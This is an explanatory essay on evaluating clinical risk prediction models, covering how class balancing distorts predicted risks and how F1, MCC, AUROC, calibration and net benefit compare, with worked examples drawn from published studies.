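Balancing the classes can do harm even when researchers balance only the training data, as they should. The F1 score on the test set is then fair, but the model's predicted risks are far too high. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) showed this for ovarian cancer in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. At the usual threshold of 50%, balancing raised F1 from 0.42 to about 0.54. Lowering the threshold to 19% on a model trained on the original data had the same effect on F1 and left the predicted risks accurate.

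### The tumours and the models

The data come from 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary, and exclude women whose doctors decided against operating. The tumour was malignant in 658 of the women in the data (20%). A risk estimate before surgery can help doctors decide whether to refer a woman to a specialist cancer surgeon.

The models used three predictors: age, the tumour's largest diameter, and the number of papillary structures (small growths projecting into it). The team trained logistic regression on 2,695 women and tested it on the other 674, of whom 140 had cancer. They either left the training data unchanged or balanced them by undersampling, copying records at random or using SMOTE. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights gave nearly the same results.

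The F1 scores in the table are calculated from the published recall and specificity. Flagging every woman would give 0.34.

| Training data | Threshold | AUROC | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Original | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Undersampled | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.53 | −1.50 |
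| Random copies | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.54 | −1.37 |
| SMOTE | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.55 | −1.32 |

The calibration intercept measures whether the predicted risks are too high or too low on average. It is 0 if they are right and negative if they are too high. It is on the log-odds scale, where the odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, so an intercept of −1.37 means the predicted odds are e^1.37 ≈ 3.9 times too high.

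At a threshold of 50%, the model trained on the original data found about 43 of the 140 cancers and raised 21 false alarms. At 19%, it found 99 cancers and raised 128 false alarms, within the range of the balanced models. The two approaches therefore sort women into high and low risk about equally well, but only the original model's predicted risks match the actual frequency of cancer.

Those percentages matter if a clinic picks its own threshold. If it wants to refer women whose risk is at least 30%, a balanced model would lead it to refer women whose real risk is only about 9%. Net benefit weighs cancers found against false alarms. At thresholds of 30% or more, it was negative for the balanced models, so referring nobody would have been better than using them.

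### Why balancing multiplies the odds

A patient's odds of having a disease are the product of two things:

odds for the patient = odds in the whole group × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common the patient's features are among the sick than among the healthy. Undersampling and random copying change how many sick and healthy patients there are, but not what either group typically looks like. They therefore change the first factor and leave the second alone. In a balanced training set the first factor is 1, whatever the real prevalence, and every patient's predicted odds are too high by the same multiple. To undo this:

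corrected odds = predicted odds × true class odds / training class odds

Suppose a model trained on balanced classes predicts a risk of 50%, and the real prevalence is 5%. The predicted odds are 1, the true class odds are 5/95 (0.053) and the training class odds are 1. Multiplying the predicted odds by the true class odds and dividing by the training class odds gives corrected odds of 0.053, or a risk of 5%. The same correction lowers a prediction of 80% to 17% and a prediction of 95% to 50%.

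The ovarian training data had 518 women with cancer and 2,177 without, so the odds of cancer were 0.24. Balancing the classes should therefore multiply the predicted odds by 4.2 and give a calibration intercept of −1.44. The three balanced models had intercepts from −1.32 to −1.50. A prediction of 50% from a balanced model corresponds to a real risk of 19%, the share of cancers in the training data. This is why lowering the threshold to 19% without balancing flagged about as many women as balancing did. AUROC hardly changed because balancing keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk.

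The team also ran simulations in which it knew the true risks. It generated 2,000 training sets for each of 24 scenarios, which varied in prevalence (1%, 10% or 30%), number of predictors (3 to 24) and training set size (2,500 or 5,000). The table compares the intercepts the formula predicts with the median intercepts that van den Goorbergh and colleagues report in their supplement for logistic regression after random copying.

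| Prevalence | Expected multiple of the odds | Expected intercept | Intercepts in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | −4.60 | −5.04 to −4.54 |
| 10% | 9 | −2.20 | −2.20 to −2.12 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.85 | −0.84 to −0.82 |

The multiple is only roughly constant. SMOTE also changes what the sick group looks like, and any model trained on few sick patients will overfit, learning accidents of the training data. An overfitted model's risks are too extreme in both directions, and multiplying all the odds by one number can't fix that. The calibration slope measures this problem. It is 1 for a good model and below 1 for one whose risks are too extreme. With 1% prevalence, 2,500 patients and 24 predictors, the slope was 0.48 for the original data, 0.31 after random copying and 0.28 after SMOTE.

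Balancing did not improve the median AUROC in any of the 24 scenarios. Undersampling sometimes lowered it a lot, because it throws away most of the data. In the scenario just described, undersampling left about 25 sick and 25 healthy patients to train on, and AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.59.

### The threshold that maximises F1

To find the threshold with the highest F1, researchers sort patients by predicted risk and calculate F1 at every possible threshold. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* proved that if the risks are well calibrated, the best threshold is half the highest F1.

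A short argument shows why. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of patients flagged plus the number who are sick:

F1 = 2TP / (flagged + sick)

Flagging one more patient with risk r adds 2r to the numerator of F1 on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2r is larger than the current F1, so flagging patients from highest risk to lowest keeps raising the score until the next patient's risk is below half of it. For example, if 100 patients are sick and a model has flagged 100 with 60 correct, F1 is 0.60. Flagging another patient with a 40% risk raises it to 120.8/201, or about 0.601, while flagging one with a 20% risk lowers it to 120.4/201, or about 0.599.

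Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold for calibrated risks is never above 0.5, and for a rare disease it is usually far lower. Suppose the prevalence is 5% and the best achievable F1 is 0.40. The best threshold is then half of that F1, or 0.20. If the same model were trained on balanced classes, its best threshold would be 0.83 by the odds formula, and it would flag the same patients.

Comparing the models at a fixed threshold of 0.5 uses the wrong cutoff for both. The original model flags only patients whose real risk is above 50%, and there may be almost none, while the balanced model flags everyone whose real risk is above 5%. The original model therefore appears not to work, and balancing appears to fix it. In the simulations with 1% prevalence, the original models had a median recall of 0 at this threshold, and therefore an F1 of 0. With 5,000 patients and 6 predictors, random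 copying raised F1 to 0.04, but so did lowering the original model's threshold to 1%. The same effect probably explains much of the increase in recall after SMOTE was applied to Shaabeth and Lafta's stroke model.

Moving the threshold to the prevalence is convenient but doesn't maximise F1 either. The original ovarian model had an F1 of 0.54 at a threshold of 19%, so its best F1 is at least 0.54, and its best threshold, which is half the best F1, should be about 27% or higher. At their default threshold, the balanced models flag more women than they would even at the threshold that maximises F1.

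The F1-maximising threshold depends on the other patients in the group, so the same woman with a 30% risk would be flagged in a group where the best F1 is 0.50 but not in one where it is 0.70. The threshold is also easy to get wrong in small samples. If a model contains no information and the prevalence is 5%, flagging everyone is the right choice. But with fewer than about 380 patients, flagging only the top-ranked patient will give a higher F1 score on that sample whenever that patient happens to be sick. Researchers should therefore choose the threshold on separate validation data, not the test set.

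### Does this hold beyond logistic regression?

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues extended the simulations to six learning methods in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (2024). Two of the methods balance the classes internally. They applied each method to the original data and to data balanced in four ways, then tested the resulting 30 models in 18 scenarios with 2,000 datasets each. Van Smeden and Van Calster worked on both this study and the ovarian cancer study, so the two are not fully independent.

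Before recalibration, no balancing method gave better calibration on average than leaving the data alone. The effect on ranking depended on the learning method. These are the median AUROCs at 2% prevalence, with 8 predictors and 1,797 training patients.

| Learning method | Original data | Undersampling | Random copies | SMOTE | SMOTE-ENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
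| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Balancing improved support vector machines a lot, so it doesn't always just do the same thing as moving the threshold. But their best result was 0.84, which plain logistic regression reached without balancing.

Carriero and colleagues then recalibrated every model by shifting its log odds by a constant. They estimated the shift from the validation patients' own outcomes, which favors the balanced models. Even so, balancing led to better calibration in only a few cases, all random forests or support vector machines. A constant shift can't change the calibration slope, which for XGBoost at 2% prevalence was 0.84 on the original data and 0.22 after SMOTE.

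The same overestimation appeared in 34,098 real intensive care patients, 17% of whom died within 90 days. Random forests trained on copied records had often stayed well calibrated in the simulations, but they overestimated risk in these patients too.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on real data in *Tipping the Balance*. They used ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and prevalences from 1.9% to 34.9%, and invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the class mix of the training data. The test data kept their original mix. The typical change in AUROC was −0.002 with random copying, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, for which lower is better, rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

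In their model for undiagnosed diabetes, the prevalence was 4%, so balancing the classes should multiply the predicted odds by 24. With XGBoost, random copying made the odds 26 times too high and undersampling made them 31 times too high, while AUROC stayed at 0.83. SMOTE made them only 6 times too high, perhaps because XGBoost could partly tell artificial patients from real ones. If so, applying the odds formula after SMOTE would make the predicted risks too low.

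The study's sepsis model predicts survival, the common outcome, so balancing made its predictions too low instead of too high. In the model for cardiovascular death, the predicted odds from the supposedly uncorrected version were already about 27 times too high, as if the developers had given the rarer class extra weight. SMOTE improved that model's Brier score from 0.201 to 0.176, but this is weak evidence about the effect of balancing if the original predictions were already distorted.

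The only clear gain in AUROC was for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised it from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

### Comparing F1 at the best threshold

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence for balancing in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*. They chose each model's threshold on validation data to maximise F1, which removes the unfair advantage balancing has at a threshold of 0.5. They also tested two methods that leave the records unchanged: weighting errors on the rarer class more heavily, and training a neural network directly on an approximation of F1.

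The table shows four of their models. The first two predict death in intensive care from tabular data. BERT, a language model, detects drug side effects in medical sentences, and DenseNet classifies bone X-rays.

| F1 | Original data | Random copies | Weighting | Trained on F1 | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.677 | 0.617 | 0.590 | | 0.500 | 0.591 |
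| Random forest | 0.755 | 0.764 | 0.770 | | 0.741 | 0.650 |
| BERT | 0.743 | 0.780 | 0.758 | 0.781 | 0.720 | |
| DenseNet | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.723 | |

Chen and colleagues conclude that random copying and weighting help powerful models, and advise against undersampling and SMOTE. Their evidence against undersampling and SMOTE is stronger than their evidence for copying and weighting. Copying raised the random forest's F1 by 0.009, but the standard deviation of its scores across the five runs was 0.031. BERT's gain of 0.037 is more convincing, at about twice its standard error, though the test had only 171 positive sentences. The study didn't measure calibration.

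Logistic regression did worse with every balancing method, even at its best threshold. Multiplying every patient's odds by a constant can't explain this, because it doesn't change how patients are ranked. The model probably did worse because it had 82 continuous measurements and could not fit all patients equally well. Balancing makes it fit the sick patients more closely and the healthy ones less closely, which can change the ranking. With random copying, its AUROC fell only from 0.941 to 0.930, but that was enough to lower F1 by 0.06.

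The X-ray scores also don't match the stated prevalence. The paper lists 333 abnormal images among 2,000 in the test set, or 17%. But DenseNet's accuracy of 0.795, recall of 0.644 and specificity of 0.933 are possible together only if about 48% of the images were abnormal. At 17%, the same recall and specificity would give an F1 of 0.65 instead of 0.75. The methods can still be compared with each other because they were all tested on the same images, but their thresholds were tuned for a different mix of normal and abnormal images.

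### The urology study and the case for ranking

Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023) viewed balancing more favourably in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*. They predicted which of 7,570 urology patients at an Amsterdam hospital would return unexpectedly within 30 days; 10% did. Their abstract reports significant increases in AUROC "ranging from" 0.74 to 0.93 and in precision from 0.35 to 0.86. These are the ranges of scores among models trained on resampled data, not scores before and after resampling. One model, the neural network, did improve by the full amount in AUROC, from 0.74 on the original data to 0.93 with SMOTE.

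| AUROC | Original data | Undersampling | SMOTE, balanced | ADASYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

According to the paper, the team resampled only the training set. But the paper also says the scores come from five-fold cross-validation "per dataset". Judging from the numbers, this seems to mean cross-validation within each resampled training set. If so, the test folds were resampled too.

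The simplest check uses logistic regression with undersampling, which had a recall of 0.66, a precision of 0.70 and an AUROC of 0.77. If half the test patients were readmitted, its specificity was 0.72, which fits that AUROC well. If only 10% were, its specificity must have been 0.97, and a model with that specificity and recall would normally have an AUROC above 0.9. At the real prevalence, a recall of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.72 give a precision of 0.21.

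The pattern of gains also suggests that the study ran SMOTE and ADASYN before making the folds. Doing so would raise AUROC through the leak already seen with preterm birth, whereas a balanced test set alone wouldn't. The flexible models, which can memorise individual records, gained most. Undersampling, which causes almost no such leak, barely raised the AUROC of XGBoost or the random forest. The study is therefore poor evidence that balancing improves ranking. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a March 2026 paper on deaths after heart surgery, nevertheless cites it for an increase in "apparent discrimination".

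Welvaars and colleagues acknowledge that their balanced models overestimate risk, but argue that such a model can still be useful if it ranks patients well and doctors only need to separate high risk from low. This is reasonable. For example, a ward that can phone 20 patients a week after discharge needs to know which 20 are most likely to return, and it doesn't matter whether the model gives them a risk of 30% or 80%.

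But under this argument, poor calibration is worth tolerating only if ranking improves, and in the studies with clean test data, balancing usually didn't improve it. Where it did, as with support vector machines for very rare outcomes, a team would still have to show that the balanced model beats a simpler one trained on the original data. The team would also have to recalibrate the predicted risks before showing them to doctors and patients, or not show them at all.

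*Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*, a review protocol from November 2025, describes a plan to pool studies from 2009 to 2024 and measure whether balancing helps when fewer than 30% of patients have the outcome. The answer could depend heavily on which studies the review includes, because balancing will look better than it is if many of them used resampled test folds, as the urology study apparently did.

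## What studies should report: the competing recommendations

Researchers disagree about whether clinical prediction studies should report F1, and about what to report with it or instead. *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (Ventura, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) recommends macro F1 and separate scores for each class, because a high AUROC can coexist with poor recall. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) advises against F1 and recommends AUROC, calibration plots and net benefit. Chicco and Jurman prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient. Net benefit has the strongest case for a model meant to guide treatment, because researchers must state how harmful a false alarm is in order to calculate it. None of these measures can correct for a test set that contains synthetic patients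 or data leaked from training.

### The case for macro F1 and scores for each class

Ventura and colleagues used the records of 17,018 adults admitted to 41 Brazilian hospitals with Covid-19 between March 2020 and August 2022. During their stay, 9.5% started dialysis and 18.0% died. The team trained an XGBoost model for each outcome with ten-fold cross-validation and left the class mix in the test folds unchanged.

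At a threshold of 50%, the model for death had an AUROC of 0.945, a macro F1 of 0.83 and a recall of 0.72. The dialysis model had an AUROC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 0.91, hardly better than the 0.905 accuracy of a rule that never predicts dialysis. It found only 37% of the patients who needed dialysis, so a hospital without dialysis machines could miss the chance to transfer many of them early.

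The next table shows the dialysis model at five thresholds. Its AUROC is about 0.93 at all of them.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1, dialysis | F1, no dialysis | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

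The low recall comes from the 50% threshold, so it isn't evidence that AUROC exaggerated how well the model ranks patients. In the team's published confusion matrices, lowering the threshold to 10% finds 89 more dialysis patients and adds 142 false alarms, or 1.6 for each extra patient found. Many hospitals would probably accept that ratio.

The team's resampling experiments support its argument better. One undersampling method cut the gap between recall and specificity for death from 0.23 to 0.04, while AUROC moved only from 0.945 to 0.941. A reader who saw only the AUROCs would not know that the model was making very different errors. Another method lowered the F1 for death from 0.72 to 0.35 and AUROC from 0.945 to 0.809. Ventura and colleagues call that drop in AUROC modest, but it means the share of patient pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 5.5% to 19.1%.

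These results support reporting precision and recall for each class more strongly than they support reporting macro F1. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% changes macro F1 by 0.01, but it raises the share of dialysis patients the model finds from 70% to 84%. The preprint *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls both kinds of measure "indispensable", while the published version recommends "class-aware metrics" more generally.

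Their complaint that researchers rely on AUROC alone is well founded. Of 26 Covid-19 models listed by DynaMed, a reference service for doctors, 23 mainly reported AUROC. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* raises the same objection to AUROC for rare outcomes, and provides methods for testing differences between F scores and for planning sample sizes. Published F1 scores often lack a confidence interval, and these methods would help with that.

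### Why Van Calster and colleagues reject F1

Van Calster and colleagues rated 32 performance measures on two criteria. Seventeen met both, 14 met one, and F1 was the only measure that met neither. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, in December 2025 with the same counts.

The first criterion is that a measure should be "proper", meaning that, on average, no wrong set of predicted risks can score better than the true risks. Van Calster and colleagues tested this by simulating 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each, with a prevalence of 30% and a decision threshold of 10%. Because they had generated the data, they knew every patient's true risk and could distort it.

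| Predicted risks | F1 | AUROC | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.500 | 0.746 | 0.231 |
| Odds divided by 2.7 | 0.559 | 0.746 | 0.210 |
| Log odds doubled | 0.562 | 0.746 | 0.204 |
| Risks pushed towards 0 or 1 on either side of the prevalence | 0.563 | 0.746 | 0.183 |

All three distorted models have a higher F1 than the true one because the threshold that maximizes F1 is about 28% here, half of the highest achievable F1. A doctor who acts at 10% wants to flag many more patients than that. Dividing the odds by 2.7 means that the model flags only patients whose true risk is above 23%, which is closer to the threshold that maximizes F1 but further from the doctor's.

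The published averages imply that, among 1,000 patients, the true model misses about 8 sick people and raises 584 false alarms, while the distorted model, which has reduced odds, misses 58 and raises 331. A threshold of 10% treats a missed sick patient as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The distorted model's 50 extra misses therefore count as much as 450 false alarms, far more than the 253 it avoids.

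Van Calster and colleagues write that F1 becomes proper, in a weaker sense, if the threshold equals the prevalence. This is only approximately right, because the prevalence and the best threshold for F1 just happen to be close in this simulation. Neither a threshold based on the prevalence nor one based on F1 accounts for how harmful a missed cancer or a needless operation is.

The second criterion is that a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or weigh the harms of errors properly. F1 does neither. It leaves out true negatives, which is a judgement about which results matter, but nobody has to justify that judgement. F1 may be reasonable for tasks such as finding lesions in a scan, where the number of true negatives may not be well defined. Van Calster and colleagues make no claim about such tasks.

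They also reject accuracy, balanced accuracy and other single scores at a fixed threshold, because these are improper too. But they allow two pairs of measures as descriptions: recall with specificity, and precision with negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who are healthy). These are the same numbers as Ventura and colleagues' precision and recall for each class, under their medical names. The two teams therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, and mainly disagree about whether to average these numbers into one score.

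The recommendations also differ over AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues reject the claim that it is misleading when a disease is rare. It isn't meant to measure how much harm errors do, so even a high AUROC can't show that a model is useful. They also reject a popular substitute, the area under the precision-recall curve. That area depends on prevalence and tends to be lower for rare diseases, so a low value doesn't mean that AUROC was too high.

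### Net benefit

Net benefit counts the sick patients a model finds and subtracts its false alarms, weighted by how harmful a false alarm is:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the decision threshold, the risk at which a doctor and patient would be undecided about whether to act. At that risk, the expected benefit of acting (t times the benefit to a sick patient) equals the expected harm ((1 − t) times the harm to a healthy one). The harm of a false alarm is therefore t/(1 − t) times the benefit of finding a sick patient. For example, someone whose threshold for a biopsy is a 10% risk of cancer accepts nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, so each false alarm counts as one-ninth of a cancer found.

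A net benefit of 0.05 is equivalent to finding five sick patients per 100 without any false alarms. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and treating everybody has a net benefit of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), where p is the prevalence. A model is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than both.

The table applies this to the classifier with recall and specificity of 0.80.

| Prevalence | Threshold t | F1 | Net benefit | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
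|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.29 | −0.0075 | −0.1875 | 0 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.29 | 0.019 | −0.056 | 0 |

In the first row, F1 is 0.80, yet the clinic would do equally well by treating everyone. In the second row, F1 is 0.29. The classifier finds 40 sick patients per 1,000 patients, but its 190 false alarms count as much as 47.5 sick patients found, so using it is worse than treating no one. If the clinic is willing to act at a risk of 10%, F1 is still 0.29, but the same false alarms count as only 21 sick patients found, and using the classifier is better than treating everyone or treating no one.

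This can be checked quickly from a confusion matrix. A classifier beats treating no one if its precision is above the threshold t, and it beats treating everyone if the share of sick people among the patients it leaves unflagged is below t. At 50% prevalence that share is exactly 20%, which explains the tie with treating everyone. At 5% prevalence the classifier is useful for thresholds between 1.3% and 17%.

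Assel and Vickers compared the two measures on four invented cancer tests, at a prevalence of 20%. They assumed that doctors would accept up to ten biopsies to find one cancer, which corresponds to a threshold of 10%.

| Test | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.111 |
| Sensitive | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.144 |
| Highly sensitive | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.146 |
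| Extremely sensitive | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.151 |
| Biopsy for everyone | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.111 |

The test with the highest F1 misses 40% of the cancers and is no better than doing a biopsy on everyone. Raising β to give recall more weight doesn't solve the problem. With β = 3, the score ranks the tests correctly at 20% prevalence. At 12.5%, F3 still ranks the extremely sensitive test first, although that test now requires 11 extra biopsies for each additional cancer it finds compared with the sensitive test, and the doctors would accept at most 10. Assel and Vickers conclude that nobody can choose the right β in advance, because it changes with prevalence. Doctors can, however, usually say at what risk they would do a biopsy.

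The same comparison is possible for the Brazilian dialysis model. If missing a dialysis patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the published recall and specificity give a net benefit of 0.032 at the model's 50% cutoff, 0.058 at 20% and 0.066 at 10%. Macro F1 is highest at 20%, so choosing the cutoff by macro F1 would give a lower net benefit than using 10%.

Net benefit also has drawbacks. Like F1, it depends on prevalence. It can never exceed the prevalence, so a value of 0.04 may be excellent for a rare disease. It also requires a threshold, and doctors disagree about which one to use. The usual answer is a decision curve, which plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that doctors consider reasonable. Ventura and colleagues object that such a curve doesn't show how a model's errors divide between missed patients and false alarms. This is true, and a good reason to print the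 confusion matrix as well.

The people who recommend net benefit are a fairly small group. Vickers introduced decision curves with a colleague in 2006 and co-wrote both of the papers that compare F1 unfavourably with net benefit. Several of Van Calster's co-authors also helped write the main guidelines in the field. Their agreement should not count as several independent judgements, but anyone can easily check the arithmetic.

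### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between a classifier's yes-or-no flags and the patients' actual outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the disease and −1 if every prediction is wrong. Unlike F1, it uses all four counts in the confusion matrix and stays the same if "healthy" becomes the positive class. In Chicco and Jurman's example, a classifier that labels every healthy person as ill has an F1 of 0.95 but an MCC of −0.03. The MCC is a better choice than F1 for anyone who wants a single number for a yes-or-no classifier and has no information about the harms of its errors.

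The main objection to the MCC is that it also depends on prevalence. With recall and specificity of 0.80, it is 0.60 when half the patients are sick and 0.31 when 5% are. Jurman now makes this objection too. In the June 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues write that the MCC "varies systematically with the base rate despite its reputation for robustness". They list it with F1 and accuracy among the unstable measures and ask for net benefit, calibration and uncertainty intervals instead.

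The MCC also doesn't account for how harmful each type of error is. Christen and colleagues' two classifiers both have an F1 of 0.77. The one that misses far more cancers has the higher MCC (0.72 versus 0.67) but the lower net benefit at a threshold of 10% (0.19 versus 0.26). In Van Calster and colleagues' simulation, the MCC was lower for the true risks (0.19) than for the three distorted versions (0.31 to 0.33).

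Jurman's editorial also agrees only partly with Van Calster. Cabitza and colleagues call AUROC over all thresholds misleading and suggest calculating it only over the range that matters to doctors. Van Calster and colleagues advise against such partial AUROCs because the same minimum acceptable recall or specificity can correspond to very different decision thresholds depending on the prevalence.

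### What the guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI, the reporting checklist that Gibson and colleagues used to audit the Kaggle tables, lists what a paper should disclose. A second guideline, PROBAST+AI, helps readers judge whether the study was done well.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items for studies to report. Researchers should describe where their data came from and how well the patients represent the people the model is for. If they corrected class imbalance, they should explain why and how, and say whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. The guideline describes evaluation as a combination of discrimination (usually AUROC), calibration and clinical utility (for example, decision curves), and does not include F1 among its examples.

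Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, turn similar concerns into 34 questions, 16 about developing a model and 18 about evaluating it. These are the ones most relevant to inflated F1 scores:

| Subject | What the reader should check |
|---|---|
| Data | Were the data sources appropriate? |
| Training after balancing | Did the researchers recalibrate the model or its predictions? |
| Testing after balancing | Did they test on data without the correction for imbalance? |
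| Split | Is there evidence that they avoided data leakage? |
| Cross-validation | Did they repeat every development step in each round? |
| Performance | Did they assess it appropriately, for example with calibration, discrimination and net benefit? |

The original heart disease analysis would have failed the questions on testing and on the split, and a reader could have worked this out from its class sizes alone.

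Ventura and colleagues think both guidelines are too general because neither specifies how to measure the shift in errors between classes when the threshold changes. They rated their own study at low risk of bias with PROBAST+AI, even though their dialysis model was poorly calibrated, with a slope of 0.60. Both findings can be correct because PROBAST+AI is used to assess whether a performance estimate is trustworthy, and a trustworthy estimate can show that a model is poor.

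The evidence on whether researchers comply is discouraging, but most of it predates the guidelines. Moons and colleagues cite a series of reviews in which most AI prediction studies were poorly reported and at high risk of bias, partly because of small samples and inadequate performance measures. Collins and colleagues give the same problems as a reason for updating their checklist. Neither set of reviews can show whether the new guidelines have helped. More recent counts vary by subject. The sepsis studies nearly always described their data sources, but the papers using the Kaggle tables said very little about where the data came from, and hardly any of the resampling studies that Intharah and colleagues read had assessed calibration.

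### Would a better measure attract the same behaviour?

Researchers may also aim for a particular score. In 2023, White and colleagues searched more than 19 million PubMed abstracts and extracted 306,888 AUROC values, including confidence limits. They found an excess of values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which papers often label "acceptable", "excellent" and "outstanding". Without any selection, the values should form a fairly smooth curve. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues say that targets such as 0.7 and 0.8 have no scientific basis.

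A likely explanation is that some researchers tried several models or analyses until one passed the next round number, then reported that one. Journals could also have produced the pattern by rejecting lower scores. But it appeared even in *PLOS ONE*, which doesn't select papers for impact or novelty, so journals are probably not the whole cause. The analysis is limited because nobody knows the exact shape the curve would have had without this behaviour. White and colleagues didn't look at F1.

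There is no reason to think F1 is safer. It has the same 0 to 1 scale and an informal target of 0.9, and researchers can also raise it by changing the test set's prevalence. According to Assel and Vickers, PubMed had fewer than 100 papers mentioning F scores for 2013 and nearly 3,000 for 2023, so the temptation to inflate them now affects many more studies. Researchers could inflate the MCC in much the same ways.

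Net benefit is harder to turn into a universal target, because its maximum is the prevalence and a good value for one disease is impossible for another. Balancing the test set would raise it, but it would also raise the net benefit of treating everyone, so a reader who sees both isn't misled so easily. (Dividing net benefit by the prevalence, as some researchers do, gives it a maximum of 1 and could bring the round numbers back.)

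A model's net benefit is meant to exceed that of treating everyone and that of treating no one, and a team can choose a threshold at which it does. At 5% prevalence, a team whose classifier has recall and specificity of 0.80 could find that it does worse than treating no one at a 20% threshold, and then report only the result at 10%. Leakage also inflates net benefit, since it adds true positives and removes false alarms. Calibration results can be misleading too, because a team can recalibrate its model on the test patients and then present the result as an independent test.

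Changing the measure would therefore remove some tricks and leave others. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing protocols in advance and sharing code and data. Fixing the threshold range in the protocol would address the most obvious problem, which is choosing the range after seeing the results, although researchers don't always follow their protocols.

### A full report for one classifier

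Van Calster and colleagues provide enough numbers for a complete example. Their model, ADNEX, estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, so that surgeons can choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The test set contained later patients, 434 with cancer and 460 with benign tumours, so its smaller class exceeded the usual minimum of 100 to 200 patients.

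The brackets give 95% intervals. All of them come from 1,000 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the test patients), except the interval for the gain over giving everyone advanced surgery, which is calculated from the four counts.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Test patients | 894 women with an ovarian tumour who had surgery, recruited 2015–2019 |
| Prevalence | 49% (434 malignant tumours) |
| Decision threshold | 10%, so missing a cancer is as bad as nine needless advanced operations |
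| Flagged | 414 with cancer, 164 without |
| Not flagged | 20 with cancer, 296 without |
| Recall | 0.95 (0.93 to 0.97) |
| Specificity | 0.64 (0.60 to 0.69) |
| Precision | 0.72 (0.68 to 0.75) |
| Negative predictive value | 0.94 (0.91 to 0.96) |
| AUROC | 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) |
| Cancers observed / cancers predicted | 1.23 (1.17 to 1.29) |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05) |
| Net benefit of ADNEX | 0.443 (0.411 to 0.475) |
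| Net benefit of advanced surgery for everyone | 0.428 |
| Net benefit of advanced surgery for no one | 0 |
| Gain over advanced surgery for everyone | 0.014 (0.004 to 0.025) |
| F1, if reported | 0.82 (0.79 to 0.84), against 0.65 for flagging everyone |

A published report would add a calibration plot, a decision curve and a plot of the predicted risks for women with and without cancer. The decision curve should cover risk thresholds from 5% to 40%, the range that clinicians in different countries considered reasonable. ADNEX was better than both default strategies throughout that range.

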